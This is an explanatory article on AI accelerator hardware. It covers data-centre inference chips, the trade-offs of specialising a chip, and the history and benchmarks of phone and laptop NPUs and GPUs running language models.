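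The ratio also depends on the chosen speed per user. A GPU's total output falls steeply as that speed nears the GPU's maximum, so choosing a speed close enough to the maximum can make the ratio arbitrarily large. In a later chart of a similar case, Nvidia labels the results a projection and uses a hypothetical, scaled-up version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. In *GTC 2026 recap* (2026), Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, objects that Nvidia's revenue figures in general leave out the cost of the hardware and assume that it is busy all year.

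Google's figures for its new chips have even less outside support. It says the 8i delivers up to 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood, and the 8t up to 2.7 times as much, but nobody has published an independent test of either. The Tom's Hardware article *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* still listed both as "coming soon" in mid-November.

Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm outside Google, ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5 397B in 8 bits on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200. At 20 tokens per second for each user, Ironwood processed 9,364 input and output tokens per second per chip, 5% more than the B200. The B200 was faster at most other settings. At 100 tokens per second for each user, Ironwood was still 19% cheaper per token, but this depends on SemiAnalysis's estimates of what the chips cost to own and run. Google engineers helped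 to tune the software.

### Other makers' choices

Cerebras makes one processor out of an entire silicon wafer, so data can cross the wafer without leaving the silicon, which avoids many of the connections between chips. Its third version has 44 GB of SRAM, as much as 88 LPUs combined. The largest models still do not fit on one wafer, so Cerebras also has to link several wafers or use external memory.

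The large cloud companies have chosen less unusual designs. ABI Research describes their chips as a way to tune data centres to their own needs. Amazon began with Inferentia for inference and Trainium for training, but now promotes newer Trainium chips for both, the opposite of Google's move. Microsoft designed Maia 200 for inference, with HBM and 272 MB of SRAM, and connects the chips with standard Ethernet instead of a special network. Meta built its early MTIA chips to recommend posts and advertisements. These chips combined a large SRAM with the cheap, low-power DRAM common in phones, because recommendation needed a lot of memory capacity but less bandwidth than a large language model.

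US export controls keep Huawei from using the most advanced foreign factories, so it makes up for slower chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend processors by optical links. In 2025 Huawei announced two versions of its next chip with the same processor but different memory. One has cheaper, slower memory for prefill and recommendations. The other has faster memory for both decode and training, which Google handles with separate chips.

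### How far should a chip specialise?

Simulations suggest that a chip for decode alone could be much smaller than a GPU. *SPAD* (2025) simulated separate prefill and decode chips running BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. For decode, 16-by-16 systolic arrays were more efficient than larger ones, because memory could not keep larger arrays busy. Larger caches helped little, since the chip reads most of the data only once per token. The cache result seems to conflict with Google's decision to triple the SRAM in the 8i, though BLOOM is an older model without experts.

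*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) argues that smaller operators pay for far more arithmetic than their few users can use, because they need several GPUs just to hold a large mixture-of-experts model. The paper recommends chips with less arithmetic, more memory capacity and lower memory bandwidth, which would also avoid the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The main objection to specialised chips is that models change faster than chips, which take two to three years to design and deploy. Groq designed its first chip for convolutional networks and had to adapt it to transformers. In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a prefill GPU with cheaper memory. Nvidia did not mention it at its main conference six months later, and Lockwood infers that the company had cancelled it. A change in how models generate text could also make decode chips less useful. Ma and Patterson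 note that diffusion models, which produce all their tokens together and then refine them, need more arithmetic rather than more bandwidth.

TPUs, however, are evidence that a specialised chip can stay useful as models change. Google designed v2 before transformers existed, and sceptics expected such a specialised chip to become outdated quickly. Transformers made up 21% of Google's production work 15 months after the first paper on them, and the basic design has lasted through Ironwood. But v2 specialised in matrix multiplication, which nearly all neural networks use, and it is riskier to design a chip for one stage of one kind of model.

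Even a chip for matrix multiplication can fit some models badly. Ironwood's arrays are 256 cells wide, so attention heads with 128 numbers can use at most half of the cells. The heads in OpenAI's gpt-oss have 64 numbers and can use at most a quarter. GPUs work on smaller tiles and lose almost nothing with either head size, according to Ibarra and colleagues.

A flexible chip is also easier to keep busy. Suppose a company needs 600 chips for inference during the day and 200 at night, for 12 hours each. If the chips can also train, the company can train on the 400 that are free at night. Dedicated inference chips would be busy only 67% of the time on average, so they would have to do 1.5 times as much work per dollar to break even. Google's claimed gain of up to 80% for the 8i would be enough, but part of that gain probably comes from general progress since Ironwood rather than from specialisation.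 A fair comparison would need a general-purpose TPU of the same generation, which Google did not make.

Operators can get some of the benefit without special chips by splitting identical chips into two groups, one for prefill and one for decode. They can then adjust the batch size for each stage and move chips between the groups when demand changes. Google has done this with its own models for years.

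In November 2026 Google announced two more systems that reuse its existing chips. The TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package for long texts. The TPU 8tx combines the 8t training chip with the Boardfly network for inference on confidential data, according to *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) and Tom's Hardware. Google is selling its training chip for inference seven months after announcing separate chips for the two jobs. Changing the memory or network around a general matrix unit is a fairly safe way to specialise, because the same silicon can serve another purpose if demand shifts. Groq's design is riskier, since a rack with 128 GB of SRAM has far too little fast memory to train a large model.

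## How did matrix units get into phones and laptops?

Phone makers began adding matrix units to their chips in 2017, two years after Google put its first TPU into service. They wanted phones to recognise faces and speech and improve photographs without sending data to a data centre. The TPU used 40 watts when busy, but a phone has no fan and gets uncomfortably hot if it gives off more than a few watts for long. A phone's battery holds roughly 15 watt-hours, which a steady load of 2 watts would drain in seven and a half hours.

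### Two research designs

*Neural Acceleration for General-Purpose Approximate Programs* (Esmaeilzadeh, Sampson and colleagues, 2012) uses the name "neural processing unit" (NPU), but for a different purpose. Its NPU was meant to speed up ordinary programs that can tolerate small errors, such as image compression. The programmer marks a function, and the compiler records its inputs and outputs, then trains a small network to imitate it. The finished program calls the NPU instead of running the function. For example, a network with eight neurons in its middle layer could replace an edge-detection function that takes nine pixels and returns one number.

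The NPU had eight multiply-add units beside the CPU core. In simulations, it made six programs 2.3 times as fast on average and cut their energy use to a third, with errors of 3 to 10% in the output. The gain depended on how much code the network replaced. A program for a robot arm ran 11 times as fast, while one that sorts colours into groups slowed down by 24%, because the function the network replaced had only 26 instructions. Running the same networks on the CPU instead of the NPU made the programs about 20 times slower than the original code. Phone makers later adopted the name NPU, but not the method of replacing ordinary code with neural networks.

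*DianNao* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2014) came closer to a modern phone NPU. The design has 256 multipliers and 16 trees of adders, so it can multiply 16 inputs by the weights of 16 outputs at once. It does 452 billion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, using 0.485 watts and 3 square millimetres of silicon. These figures come from a finished layout for a 65-nanometre process, not from a manufactured chip, and the power figure excludes main memory.

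Memory was the designers' main concern. According to a project history by ICT, the Chinese research institute where some of the team worked, memory bandwidth was the main limitation of an accelerator that team member Olivier Temam had proposed in 2012. Chen and colleagues calculated that one large layer would need 120 GB/s of memory traffic if the chip fetched every number from memory each time it needed it. Keeping inputs on the chip removed much of that traffic, but each weight still had to arrive once per input. With main memory included, DianNao was 118 times as fast as a CPU core with vector instructions but used only 21 times less energy, because it still had to fetch the weights from DRAM.

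Chen and colleagues' design was for inference only. Researchers would have liked a chip that also did training, but they were a small market compared with people who only wanted to run a trained network. Two of the team, Tianshi Chen and Yunji Chen, later founded Cambricon, whose design Huawei used in its first phone NPU.

### Cameras, faces and speech

Huawei announced the Kirin 970 phone chip on 2 September 2017. Its neural processing unit (NPU) was rated at 1.92 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about three times the theoretical speed of the GPU in Huawei's previous chip (AnandTech, *Huawei Shows Unannounced Kirin 970 at IFA 2017*, 2017). Huawei (2017) presented the NPU as an addition to cloud services, not a replacement for them.

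Apple announced the A11 chip ten days later. Its Neural Engine did up to 600 billion operations per second and was best known for running Face ID, which unlocks the iPhone X. The phone projects thousands of infrared dots onto the user's face, and a neural network compares the resulting depth map and image with stored data. Unlocking has to work in a fraction of a second, even without a network connection, and few users would want to send a scan of their face to a server every time.

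Networks for such jobs were small enough for a phone. MobileNet, an image-recognition network that Google released in 2017, has 4.2 million weights and needs about 570 million MACs per picture. Processing 30 pictures per second takes 34 billion operations per second, or 6% of the A11's rating. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 4.2 MB, so a chip with a few megabytes of SRAM can hold them all and rarely has to read DRAM. The first phone NPUs were therefore effective with little memory bandwidth, but language models a thousand times as large need much more.

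Google tried a separate chip first. It announced the Edge TPU in July 2018, rated at 4 TOPS at 2 watts for 8-bit numbers, and sold it on small boards for cameras, sensors and factory equipment. A grid of 64 by 64 MAC units would reach that rating at about 490 MHz. The Pixel 4 phone of 2019 had a version of the Edge TPU called the Pixel Neural Core, which Google used for face unlocking, photography and transcribing speech. Google left it out of the next Pixel, then put a TPU inside the Pixel's main processor in 2021. An integrated NPU doesn't need its own package and memory, and can exchange data with the camera circuits on the same chip.

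Qualcomm added its matrix unit to Hexagon, a processor that its phone chips already had. Hexagon began as a digital signal processor, which handles sound and radio signals with little power. Qualcomm first gave it wide vector instructions for image processing, and then the matrix unit in the Snapdragon 855, which reached phones in 2019.

The table gives makers' peak ratings:

| First products | Hardware | Rating (TOPS) |
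|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Huawei Kirin 970 | 1.9 (16-bit) |
| 2017 | Apple A11 | 0.6 |
| 2018 | Apple A12 | 5 |
| 2018 | Google Edge TPU | 4 (8-bit) |
| 2019 | Qualcomm Snapdragon 855 | 7 (whole chip) |
| 2020 | Apple M1 (Macs) | 11 |
| 2023 | AMD Ryzen 7040 (laptops) | 10 |
| 2023 | Intel Core Ultra (laptops) | about 11 |
| 2024 | Qualcomm Snapdragon X Elite (laptops) | 45 (8-bit) |
| 2024 | AMD Ryzen AI 300 (laptops) | 50 |
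| 2024 | Intel Core Ultra 200V (laptops) | 48 |

Part of the growth in TOPS ratings comes from changes in which operations chipmakers count. In autumn 2023 Apple rated the Neural Engine in its A17 Pro phone chip at 35 TOPS and the one in its M3 laptop chip at 18, though both had 16 cores. The ratings most likely differ because the first counts 8-bit operations and the second counts 16-bit ones.

### Inside a mobile NPU

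Most NPUs combine a matrix unit with a vector unit, which applies one instruction to a row of numbers. Hao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones*, list Qualcomm, Huawei, AMD and Intel among the makers that use this arrangement, and describe Qualcomm's Hexagon in detail. Because Qualcomm does not publish the instructions for its matrix unit, they worked them out from its software. Hexagon has four main parts:

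- The matrix unit multiplies tiles of 32 by 32 numbers. It adds up the products of successive pairs of tiles in its own accumulator, then writes out one finished tile.
- Four to six vector units, each 1,024 bits wide, do softmax, normalisation and conversions between number formats. An instruction can process 64 numbers of 16 bits.
- A small processor with six to eight threads controls both. The compiler decides in advance which operations run together, so the chip needs little control hardware.
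- A local SRAM of 8 MiB feeds the matrix unit, which cannot read from anywhere else. Software has to schedule every transfer between it and the phone's DRAM.

To multiply two large matrices, the program copies blocks of both into the local SRAM, usually while the matrix unit works on the previous blocks. A tile of 16-bit values takes up 2 KB, the amount the SRAM can deliver to the matrix unit in one burst, according to *T-MAN* (2025). The SRAM holds 4,096 such tiles. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs would fill it completely at 4 bits per weight, leaving no room for inputs or results. A language model therefore has to stream its weights from DRAM.

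Hao and colleagues measured the NPU's matrix unit at 12 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a single vector thread at 33 billion, with all the data already in local SRAM. Six vector threads, each running at that speed, would together still be about 60 times slower than the matrix unit. The NPU could read DRAM at about 60 GB/s in large regular blocks, but the vector unit's own path reached less than 30 GB/s.

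These measurements give a ridge point of about 200 operations per byte, close to the 208 calculated from Nvidia's ratings for Rubin in 16-bit arithmetic. The phone has much less arithmetic throughput and bandwidth than Rubin, but the ratio between them is nearly the same. With one user, decoding performs far fewer operations per byte than the ridge point.

A single token also fills only one of a tile's 32 rows, so 97% of the matrix unit's work is wasted. The phone-assistant software described in *Tandem* (2026) therefore uses the matrix unit to process the prompt and the vector units to generate ordinary text. Hao and colleagues propose filling some of the empty rows by having the model generate several answers at once and keeping the best.

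A phone's NPU shares DRAM with the CPU and GPU, so all three can use one copy of the data. A desktop graphics card has separate memory, so the computer has to copy data to it first. *MUSE* (2025), which runs image and video search on phones, points out that shared memory reduces both copying and delay. But *HeteroVDiff* (2026), which splits video generation between the NPU and GPU of a Samsung phone, explains that the GPU's software and the NPU's software must both register the same region of memory before one processor can read the other's results. The processors also compete for bandwidth and capacity, and that phone had about 10.9 GiB available in total.

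### The 40 TOPS laptop

Microsoft tried to make the NPU a reason to buy a new laptop. In May 2024 it introduced the name Copilot+ PC for Windows computers with an NPU of at least 40 TOPS and at least 16 GB of memory. At the time only Qualcomm's Snapdragon X chips qualified, with 45 TOPS. Intel's laptop NPUs had about 11 TOPS and AMD's had 16, but later that year both companies released chips that passed the threshold.

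The first features to use the NPU included translated captions for speech, image generation in Paint, and video-call effects such as blurring the background. Microsoft later added Phi Silica, a small language model that summarises and rewrites text, to Windows. Running these tasks on the NPU frees the CPU and GPU and saves battery power, especially when effects run throughout a long call.

The best-known feature was Recall, which takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can search for things they have seen. Models on the laptop read and index the screenshots. Security researchers found that the preview version kept the text from the screenshots in an unencrypted database that other programs could read. Microsoft postponed the release, encrypted the data, made the feature optional and released it in April 2025.

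The 40 TOPS requirement was a poor guide to how well a laptop would run a language model, because memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can generate text. Microsoft required a recent type of memory but set no minimum bandwidth. The requirement for 16 GB of memory was arguably more useful, since it left room for a model with a few billion weights alongside the user's other programs.

### Why Microsoft dropped the label

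In September 2026 Brett Ostrum, who runs Microsoft's Surface business, told Windows Central that the company no longer called its new Surface computers Copilot+ PCs, though they still met the requirements (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft is quietly killing the Copilot+ PC brand*). Kedar Kondap, Qualcomm's head of computing, expected the same features to continue, probably without the name. Windows features still depend on the 40 TOPS threshold.

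Journalists give two explanations for Microsoft's move away from the Copilot PC branding, and Microsoft has endorsed neither. Bowden (2026), in *Microsoft backs away from Copilot PC branding as OEMs abandon the label*, blames the trouble with Recall, which damaged the name soon after its launch, and notes that other manufacturers had been dropping it for two years. TechSpot's *Nobody wanted an "AI PC," so Microsoft stopped calling it that* (2026) blames a lack of demand. People bought the laptops because they needed a new computer, and the new ones happened to have NPUs. Dell acknowledged in January 2026 that AI alone was not enough reason for people to buy a PC.

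The second explanation better accounts for the retreat by other companies, since a security problem in one Windows feature would not have stopped them from advertising their own AI hardware. Memory had also become scarce, partly because of demand from AI data centres, and Microsoft had started selling some Surface models with only 8 GB. TechSpot points out that this is below the original standard, so Ostrum's statement that the new devices meet the requirements can't be true of every model on sale.

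The Copilot+ name is still in some use. At an event in October, Microsoft's head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, said that over 40% of the laptops being built for business were Copilot+ PCs, and that Windows PCs ran more than 2 trillion inferences locally each month (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*). The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a single video call can produce many inferences. If each frame counts as one, an hour of background blur at 30 frames per second produces 108,000, and about 18.5 million hours of calls a month would produce 2 trillion.

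### Matrix units in consumer GPUs

The second way to bring matrix units to consumers was to build them into the GPU. Nvidia did this for video games in September 2018, a year after the V100, with its RTX 20 series of graphics cards. Games used the tensor cores mainly for DLSS, in which the GPU draws each frame at a low resolution and a neural network produces a sharper one. DLSS made games smoother, which gave players a reason to pay for tensor cores, much as better cameras had persuaded people to buy the first phones with NPUs.

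The fastest of the first cards, the RTX 2080 Ti, had 544 tensor cores and was rated at about 215 TOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, more than 50 times the rating of the Edge TPU announced the same summer. It also drew up to about 250 watts, compared with 2 watts for the Edge TPU. By these ratings, the Edge TPU did a little over twice as many operations per joule. That is a modest lead for such a specialised chip, especially since the card's power figure includes 11 GB of fast memory.

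Apple took longer to add matrix units to its GPUs. Its laptop chips had contained a Neural Engine since 2020, but developers who ran language models on Macs mostly used the GPU, which they could program more freely. Apple's own MLX library for machine learning runs on the CPU and GPU, not on the Neural Engine. Apple put a matrix unit, which it calls a Neural Accelerator, in every GPU core of the A19 phone chip in September 2025 and the M5 laptop chip a month later. Both chips also have a Neural Engine.

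Apple says the M5's GPU has over four times the peak AI performance of the M4's. Memory bandwidth rose much less, so the main gains are a shorter wait for the first token and faster image generation.

Some phone GPUs still lack matrix units. The GPU in Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite has none, according to *HeteroVDiff*, so software has to manage all the data reuse that the NPU's matrix unit handles in hardware. This works fairly well for ordinary matrix products but less well for attention, which reuses data much less.

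### Computers sold for local AI

For large models, how a computer shares its memory matters as much as the matrix unit. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 GB at 4 bits each, more than the 32 GB on the RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card of 2025. A Mac's GPU uses the computer's main memory, and Apple sold the 2024 Mac mini, a small desktop, with up to 64 GB. That Mac can hold the model, but its memory is much slower, at 273 GB/s compared with 1,792 GB/s for the card.

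The Information's *Microsoft Debuts Nvidia-Powered PCs with On-Device AI, Following Apple’s Breakout Hit* reported in October 2026 that the Mac mini had become popular with AI users and app developers because it could run models locally, and described Microsoft's new computers as a response. Mac mini sales are only indirect evidence of local AI, though, because some buyers use the machines to run software agents that send requests to a model in the cloud.

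Microsoft and Nvidia presented the new Windows PCs on 7 October. The PCs use Nvidia's RTX Spark, which combines a Blackwell GPU with up to 6,144 cores, an Arm-based CPU with up to 20 cores, and up to 128 GB of shared memory (Telecompaper's *Microsoft launches new Surface laptops with Nvidia, Windows expands local AI capabilities*). Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra started at $2,599 and went on sale alongside machines from Dell, HP, Lenovo, Asus and MSI. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft plays the Windows card in the AI game* that Microsoft's Copilot assistant will be able to read files on the PC, carry out actions and run models locally.

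The News International's *Microsoft, Nvidia CEOs unveil breakthrough AI laptop at San Francisco event* (2026) gives the chip's speed as up to one petaflop, 25 times the 40 TOPS threshold, but the two figures probably measure different things. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small 2025 desktop with the same number of GPU cores, has the same one-petaflop rating, but only for 4-bit matrices with zeros skipped. If RTX Spark's rating assumes the same conditions, its dense 8-bit speed would be about 250 TOPS, or six times the threshold.

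Microsoft says the laptop can run models with more than 120 billion weights. To fit large models, Microsoft uses very narrow formats, such as 3 bits for its own coding model and 2 bits for an Nvidia model with over 70 billion weights. The 2-bit model needs just over 20 GB. Microsoft also plans to offer DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose 284 billion weights would take up 142 GB at 4 bits, so it can fit in 128 GB only at about 3.5 bits or fewer. Microsoft promises that the 3-bit model keeps its coding quality, but buyers would need independent tests because accuracy below 4 bits depends heavily on the model and method.

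Millward reports that Microsoft also compared the new PCs with Apple's M5 Pro, claiming that they produce the first token about twice as fast, images four times as fast and video six times as fast. All three tasks depend heavily on arithmetic. These figures don't cover the speed of generating text after the first token, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

### NPU or GPU?

An NPU suits small jobs that run often or for a long time. It has few threads and little control hardware, and it can work while the larger GPU stays idle. A GPU needs more power, and running an AI program on it may slow down a game or video editor. But a GPU's matrix units share registers, caches and schedulers that the GPU needs anyway, so they require less extra hardware than a separate processor would.

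The GPU's main software advantage is that programmers can write code for it directly to support a new number format or type of attention. On Hexagon, most developers have to use Qualcomm's closed library, which allows only one scale for each output channel of the weights, or for the whole matrix, instead of one for each small group. Hao and colleagues link this limit to the matrix unit, which Qualcomm originally designed for networks quantized in that coarser way. On a set of school mathematics problems, a small Llama model with 4-bit weights scored 32.6% with grouped scales and 3.4% with the library's format.

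Hao and colleagues got around this by converting grouped 4-bit weights to 16 bits on the vector units before multiplying. They sped up the conversion with lookup tables, and on some matrix products their program ran up to 19 times as fast as a baseline without these techniques. Developers can therefore run newer models on an NPU, but doing so takes far more effort than most apps justify. Newer matrix units also accept more number formats. The one in the Snapdragon 8 Elite supports FP8 and whole numbers as short as 2 bits.

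Moving a model from the NPU to the GPU of the same chip doesn't raise its maximum decoding speed, because both read the weights from the same DRAM. Nvidia's separate graphics cards can exceed that speed because they have their own fast memory, but they have less of it and use more power. Phone and laptop makers therefore mostly offer both an NPU and a GPU. They use the NPU for cameras, calls and background features, while developers generally use the GPU for larger models that users download themselves.

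## How well do phones and laptops run language models?

Recent phones can generate text faster than most people read, using models with up to about 8 billion weights. A laptop with 24 GB of memory can run a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. Matrix units mainly shorten the wait for the first token. After that, speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth and, on phones, also on software and heat.

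### Apple's M5 against the M4

Apple compared two similar MacBook Pro laptops with 24 GB of memory, one with an M4 chip and one with an M5. Each laptop read a 4,096-token prompt and wrote 128 more tokens, using the MLX library:

| Model | Weights | Speedup, first token | Speedup, later tokens | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16-bit | 3.57× | 1.27× | 4.4 GB |
| Qwen3 8B | 16-bit | 3.62× | 1.24× | 17.5 GB |
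| Qwen3 8B | 4-bit | 3.97× | 1.24× | 5.6 GB |
| Qwen3 14B | 4-bit | 4.06× | 1.19× | 9.2 GB |
| gpt-oss 20B | 4-bit | 3.33× | 1.24× | 12.1 GB |
| Qwen3 30B | 4-bit | 3.52× | 1.25× | 17.3 GB |

The roofline model predicts this pattern. Apple rates the peak AI performance of the M5's GPU, which has new matrix units, at over four times the M4's, while memory bandwidth rose 28%, from 120 to 153 GB/s. Prefill should speed up about fourfold because arithmetic limits it, while decode should gain at most 28% because memory bandwidth limits it. All six results fit these predictions. The two mixtures of experts, gpt-oss 20B and Qwen3 30B, gained least in prefill, perhaps because each expert receives only part of the prompt and so uses the matrix units less fully.

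How much faster the M5 seems to a user than the M4 depends on the length of the answer. With the 14-billion-weight model, the M5 produced its first token in under 10 seconds, so the M4 took up to about 40. After that, the M5 would generate about 17 tokens per second, based on dividing its bandwidth by the 9.2 GB in use. On these figures, a 1,000-token answer would take about 70 seconds on the M5 and 112 on the M4, making the M5 1.6 times as fast. With a short prompt, it would be close to 1.2 times as fast.

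### Is a phone's NPU faster than its CPU?

*When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* (Li, Qi and Chen, 2026) found that a phone's NPU was slower than its CPU at matrix products in prefill but sped up decode. By the same reasoning as above, the NPU should be much faster in prefill and have little advantage in decode. The tests ran four models with 3 to 8 billion 4-bit weights in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program, on a phone with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip. In prefill, matrix products took 1.27 to 1.62 times as long on the NPU as on six CPU cores. In decode, using the NPU made the whole process 1.05 to 1.20 times as fast.

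Running Llama 3.2 3B with all its layers on the NPU also drained the battery more than running it on the CPU alone, by 22% for a prompt of about 320 tokens, 32% for 640 and 51% for 1,280. The difference grew with prompt length because prefill was the stage in which the NPU was slower.

Li and colleagues traced the poor results to three problems:

- The program had no NPU version of its main attention operation. The CPU had to do this step, after extra copying and rearranging of data, and took up to 1.5 times as long as in a CPU-only run.
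- The CPU has to send the NPU a request for every operation. For small ones, such as normalisation, the whole exchange took 8 to 22 times as long as the calculation.
- Volunteers had spent years improving the program's CPU code, while its NPU code was new.

Two months later, *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger benchmark and identified the third problem more precisely. The researchers tested five programs on four phones, with over 400 combinations of phone, model, program and processor. They read llama.cpp's source code and found that its matrix products used only the NPU's vector units, leaving the matrix unit idle. In their tests, the matrix unit did 7.96 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 0.33 trillion for the vector units.

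One of their phones, the Xiaomi 14, has the same chip as the phone in the earlier study. The table shows its speeds with Llama 3.2 3B, for prompts and answers of 256 tokens. MNN is Alibaba's program and MLLM a community project, and both use Qualcomm's own library for the NPU:

| Program | Processor | Prefill (tokens per second) | Decode (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | CPU | 59 | 17.1 |
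| llama.cpp | NPU | 15 | 3.9 |
| MNN | CPU | 113 | 23.7 |
| MNN | NPU | 440 | 7.5 |
| MLLM | NPU | 675 | no result |

With software that uses the matrix unit, the NPU processed the prompt four to six times as fast as the best CPU result. So llama.cpp, not the chip, caused the reversed order in prefill and probably much of the extra battery drain. An app built on that version of llama.cpp would still have had both problems.

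The studies also disagree about decode, and the reason is less clear. Using llama.cpp with the same chip and model, Li and colleagues found the NPU slightly faster than the CPU, while Cai and colleagues found it less than a quarter as fast. They used different llama.cpp versions, thread settings and prompt lengths. Thread settings could explain part of the gap, because Cai and colleagues found that decode on either processor slowed sharply when a program ran more threads than it had cores to use.

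### Speed and energy on a newer phone

On the OnePlus 15, a 2025 phone, Cai and colleagues also measured how much energy the main chip used. These results are for Qwen2.5 1.5B, again with 256 tokens in and out. GENIE is Qualcomm's own program:

| Processor and program | Prefill (tokens per second) | Prefill (millijoules per token) | Decode (tokens per second) | Decode (millijoules per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
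| CPU, llama.cpp | 300 | 15 | 56 | 97 |
| GPU, llama.cpp | 755 | 11 | 50 | 140 |
| NPU, llama.cpp | 115 | 76 | 33 | 160 |
| NPU, GENIE | 1,464 | 5.6 | 23 | 320 |
| NPU, MLLM | 967 | 4.1 | 34 | 87 |

GENIE's prefill was nearly five times as fast as the CPU's and used about a third of the energy, but its decode was less than half as fast and used over three times the energy. For a 256-token prompt and a 256-token answer, using GENIE for prefill and the CPU for decode would take 26 joules, compared with 29 for the CPU alone and 83 for GENIE alone. For a 4,096-token prompt and the same length of answer, the combination would use 48 joules and the CPU alone 86, if the energy per token stayed the same. The NPU is therefore most useful for long prompts with short answers, such as summarising a document.

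MLLM used slightly less energy than the CPU even in decode, because it also converts the inputs of each layer to 16-bit whole numbers. This conversion more than doubled GENIE's speed with two Llama models, but it raised their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by 5% for the 3-billion-weight model and 21% for the 1-billion-weight model. The library uses one scale for a whole matrix of inputs, which makes it sensitive to outliers.

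The same conversion produced an exception to the usual result that CPUs decode faster than NPUs. With Qwen2.5 7B, GENIE generated 16.8 tokens per second on the OnePlus 15's NPU, compared with 14.3 for llama.cpp on the CPU. A larger model does more work per operation, so fixed delays take up a smaller share of the time.

Laptops show the same energy advantage in prefill. *TileFuse* (2026) moved only the matrix products from the GPU to the NPU on two AMD laptop chips and measured the current drawn by the whole machine. It reported that, for Llama 3 8B and a 4,096-token prompt, the move cut energy use by 65% on one chip and 53% on the other.

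### Google's much larger gains

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025), who are Google engineers, report in *Unlocking Peak Performance on Qualcomm NPU with LiteRT* that a phone's NPU ran models up to 100 times as fast as its CPU and 10 times as fast as its GPU. LiteRT is Google's software for running models on devices. They tested 72 image, sound and text models, most of them small enough to run in under 5 milliseconds on the NPU. Such models usually take inputs of a fixed size, and 64 of the 72 ran entirely on the NPU.

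They also tested FastVLM 0.5B, a small model that describes images, with attention code written for the NPU. It processed more than 11,000 tokens per second in prefill but only about 100 in decode. *Phase Matters* (2026) ran the same model on a Qualcomm NPU and measured 197 tokens per second in prefill and 113 in decode, compared with 121 and 95 on the CPU. Decode speeds were similar in the two NPU tests, but prefill speeds differed 56-fold. Prefill speed depends much more than decode speed on the software and on how well the prompt fills the matrix unit.

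Video and speech suit an NPU better than chat does, because they arrive as a steady stream of equal pieces. Parikh, Li and colleagues (2026), also from Google, report in *Building real-world on-device AI with LiteRT and NPU* that Argmax's speech-recognition software ran more than twice as fast on NPUs as on GPUs. They also report that Google Meet could use a model 25 times larger to separate people from their background without losing speed.

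### Why text generation fits an NPU badly

Memory access partly limits how well phone NPUs run language models. On the Xiaomi 15, Cai and colleagues measured 57 to 60 GB/s when the CPU or GPU read from DRAM, but only 40 GB/s when the NPU read from it directly. Copying data into the NPU's local SRAM first could in theory supply 74 GB/s, but only if programmers overlap the copying with the calculation and move more than a megabyte at a time. Attention during decoding uses many small matrix products, and multiplying queries by keys took 10 to 13 times as long on the NPU as on the CPU.

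Delays in starting operations also slow decoding. Decode needed about 533 operations per token, and each exchange between CPU and NPU took 20 to 30 microseconds, even where the calculation took only one to three. If every operation needed its own exchange, the delays would add 11 to 16 milliseconds per token. That would limit decoding to 60 to 95 tokens per second even if the calculations took no time.

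The third difficulty is that mobile NPUs run programs compiled for inputs of one fixed size, while prefill handles hundreds of tokens at once and decode handles only one. If a phone uses the prefill program for decode, it has to pad each token with hundreds of empty positions. *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that this made decode up to eight times slower. Loading a separate decode program avoids the padding, but phones rarely have enough memory to keep both programs loaded, and switching between them took 29% of decode time in the paper's tests with 1,000 tokens of context.

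Text also grows during decode, but the compiled program has to reserve room for the longest text it may handle. A program compiled for 4,096 tokens computes attention over all 4,096 positions even when the text has only 100 tokens. In Cai and colleagues' tests, raising this maximum from 16 to 4,096 tokens cut the speed of Llama 3.2 1B from 61.6 to 47.0 tokens per second. The number of tokens actually written made almost no difference to the speed.

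### Giving the NPU more work at once

Chunking solves the problem for prefill. The software cuts the prompt into pieces of, for example, 256 tokens and runs the same compiled program on each. The KV cache keeps the keys and values from earlier pieces available to later ones, so the result is the same as processing the whole prompt at once. Only the last piece needs padding. A 1,000-token prompt takes four pieces, and padding fills 2% of the positions, while a 260-token prompt takes two, and padding fills almost half. Chen and colleagues also load the decode program a few layers at a time while these pieces run, which hides the delay of switching programs.

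Chunks also let processors share the work. Once the first chunk has passed through layer 1, the GPU can take it through layer 2 while the NPU starts the second chunk on layer 1. *HeteroMosaic* (Jun, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on three AMD laptop chips. On the chip whose GPU and NPU were most evenly matched, using both was up to 1.73 times as fast as the GPU alone and up to 1.78 times as fast as the NPU alone, with up to 45% less energy. The benefit is smaller when one processor is much faster than the other.

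During decode, speculative decoding gives the matrix unit several guessed tokens to check at once. Qualcomm's unit works on 32 rows at a time, so checking 32 tokens takes hardly longer than checking one. Chen and colleagues take guesses from documents the user has supplied, since an answer about a document often repeats its wording. This avoids the memory needed for a second model. With existing versions of this method, over three-quarters of the guesses were shorter than 8 tokens, which left most rows empty. Another 22% of the NPU's capacity was used on guesses that the model rejected. Chen and colleagues lengthened the guesses by reusing rejected tokens, many of which turned out to be right a few steps later. On three phones, their full system was 1.06 to 3.81 times as fast as the version without these methods, and cut energy use by a factor of 1.11 to 4.18.

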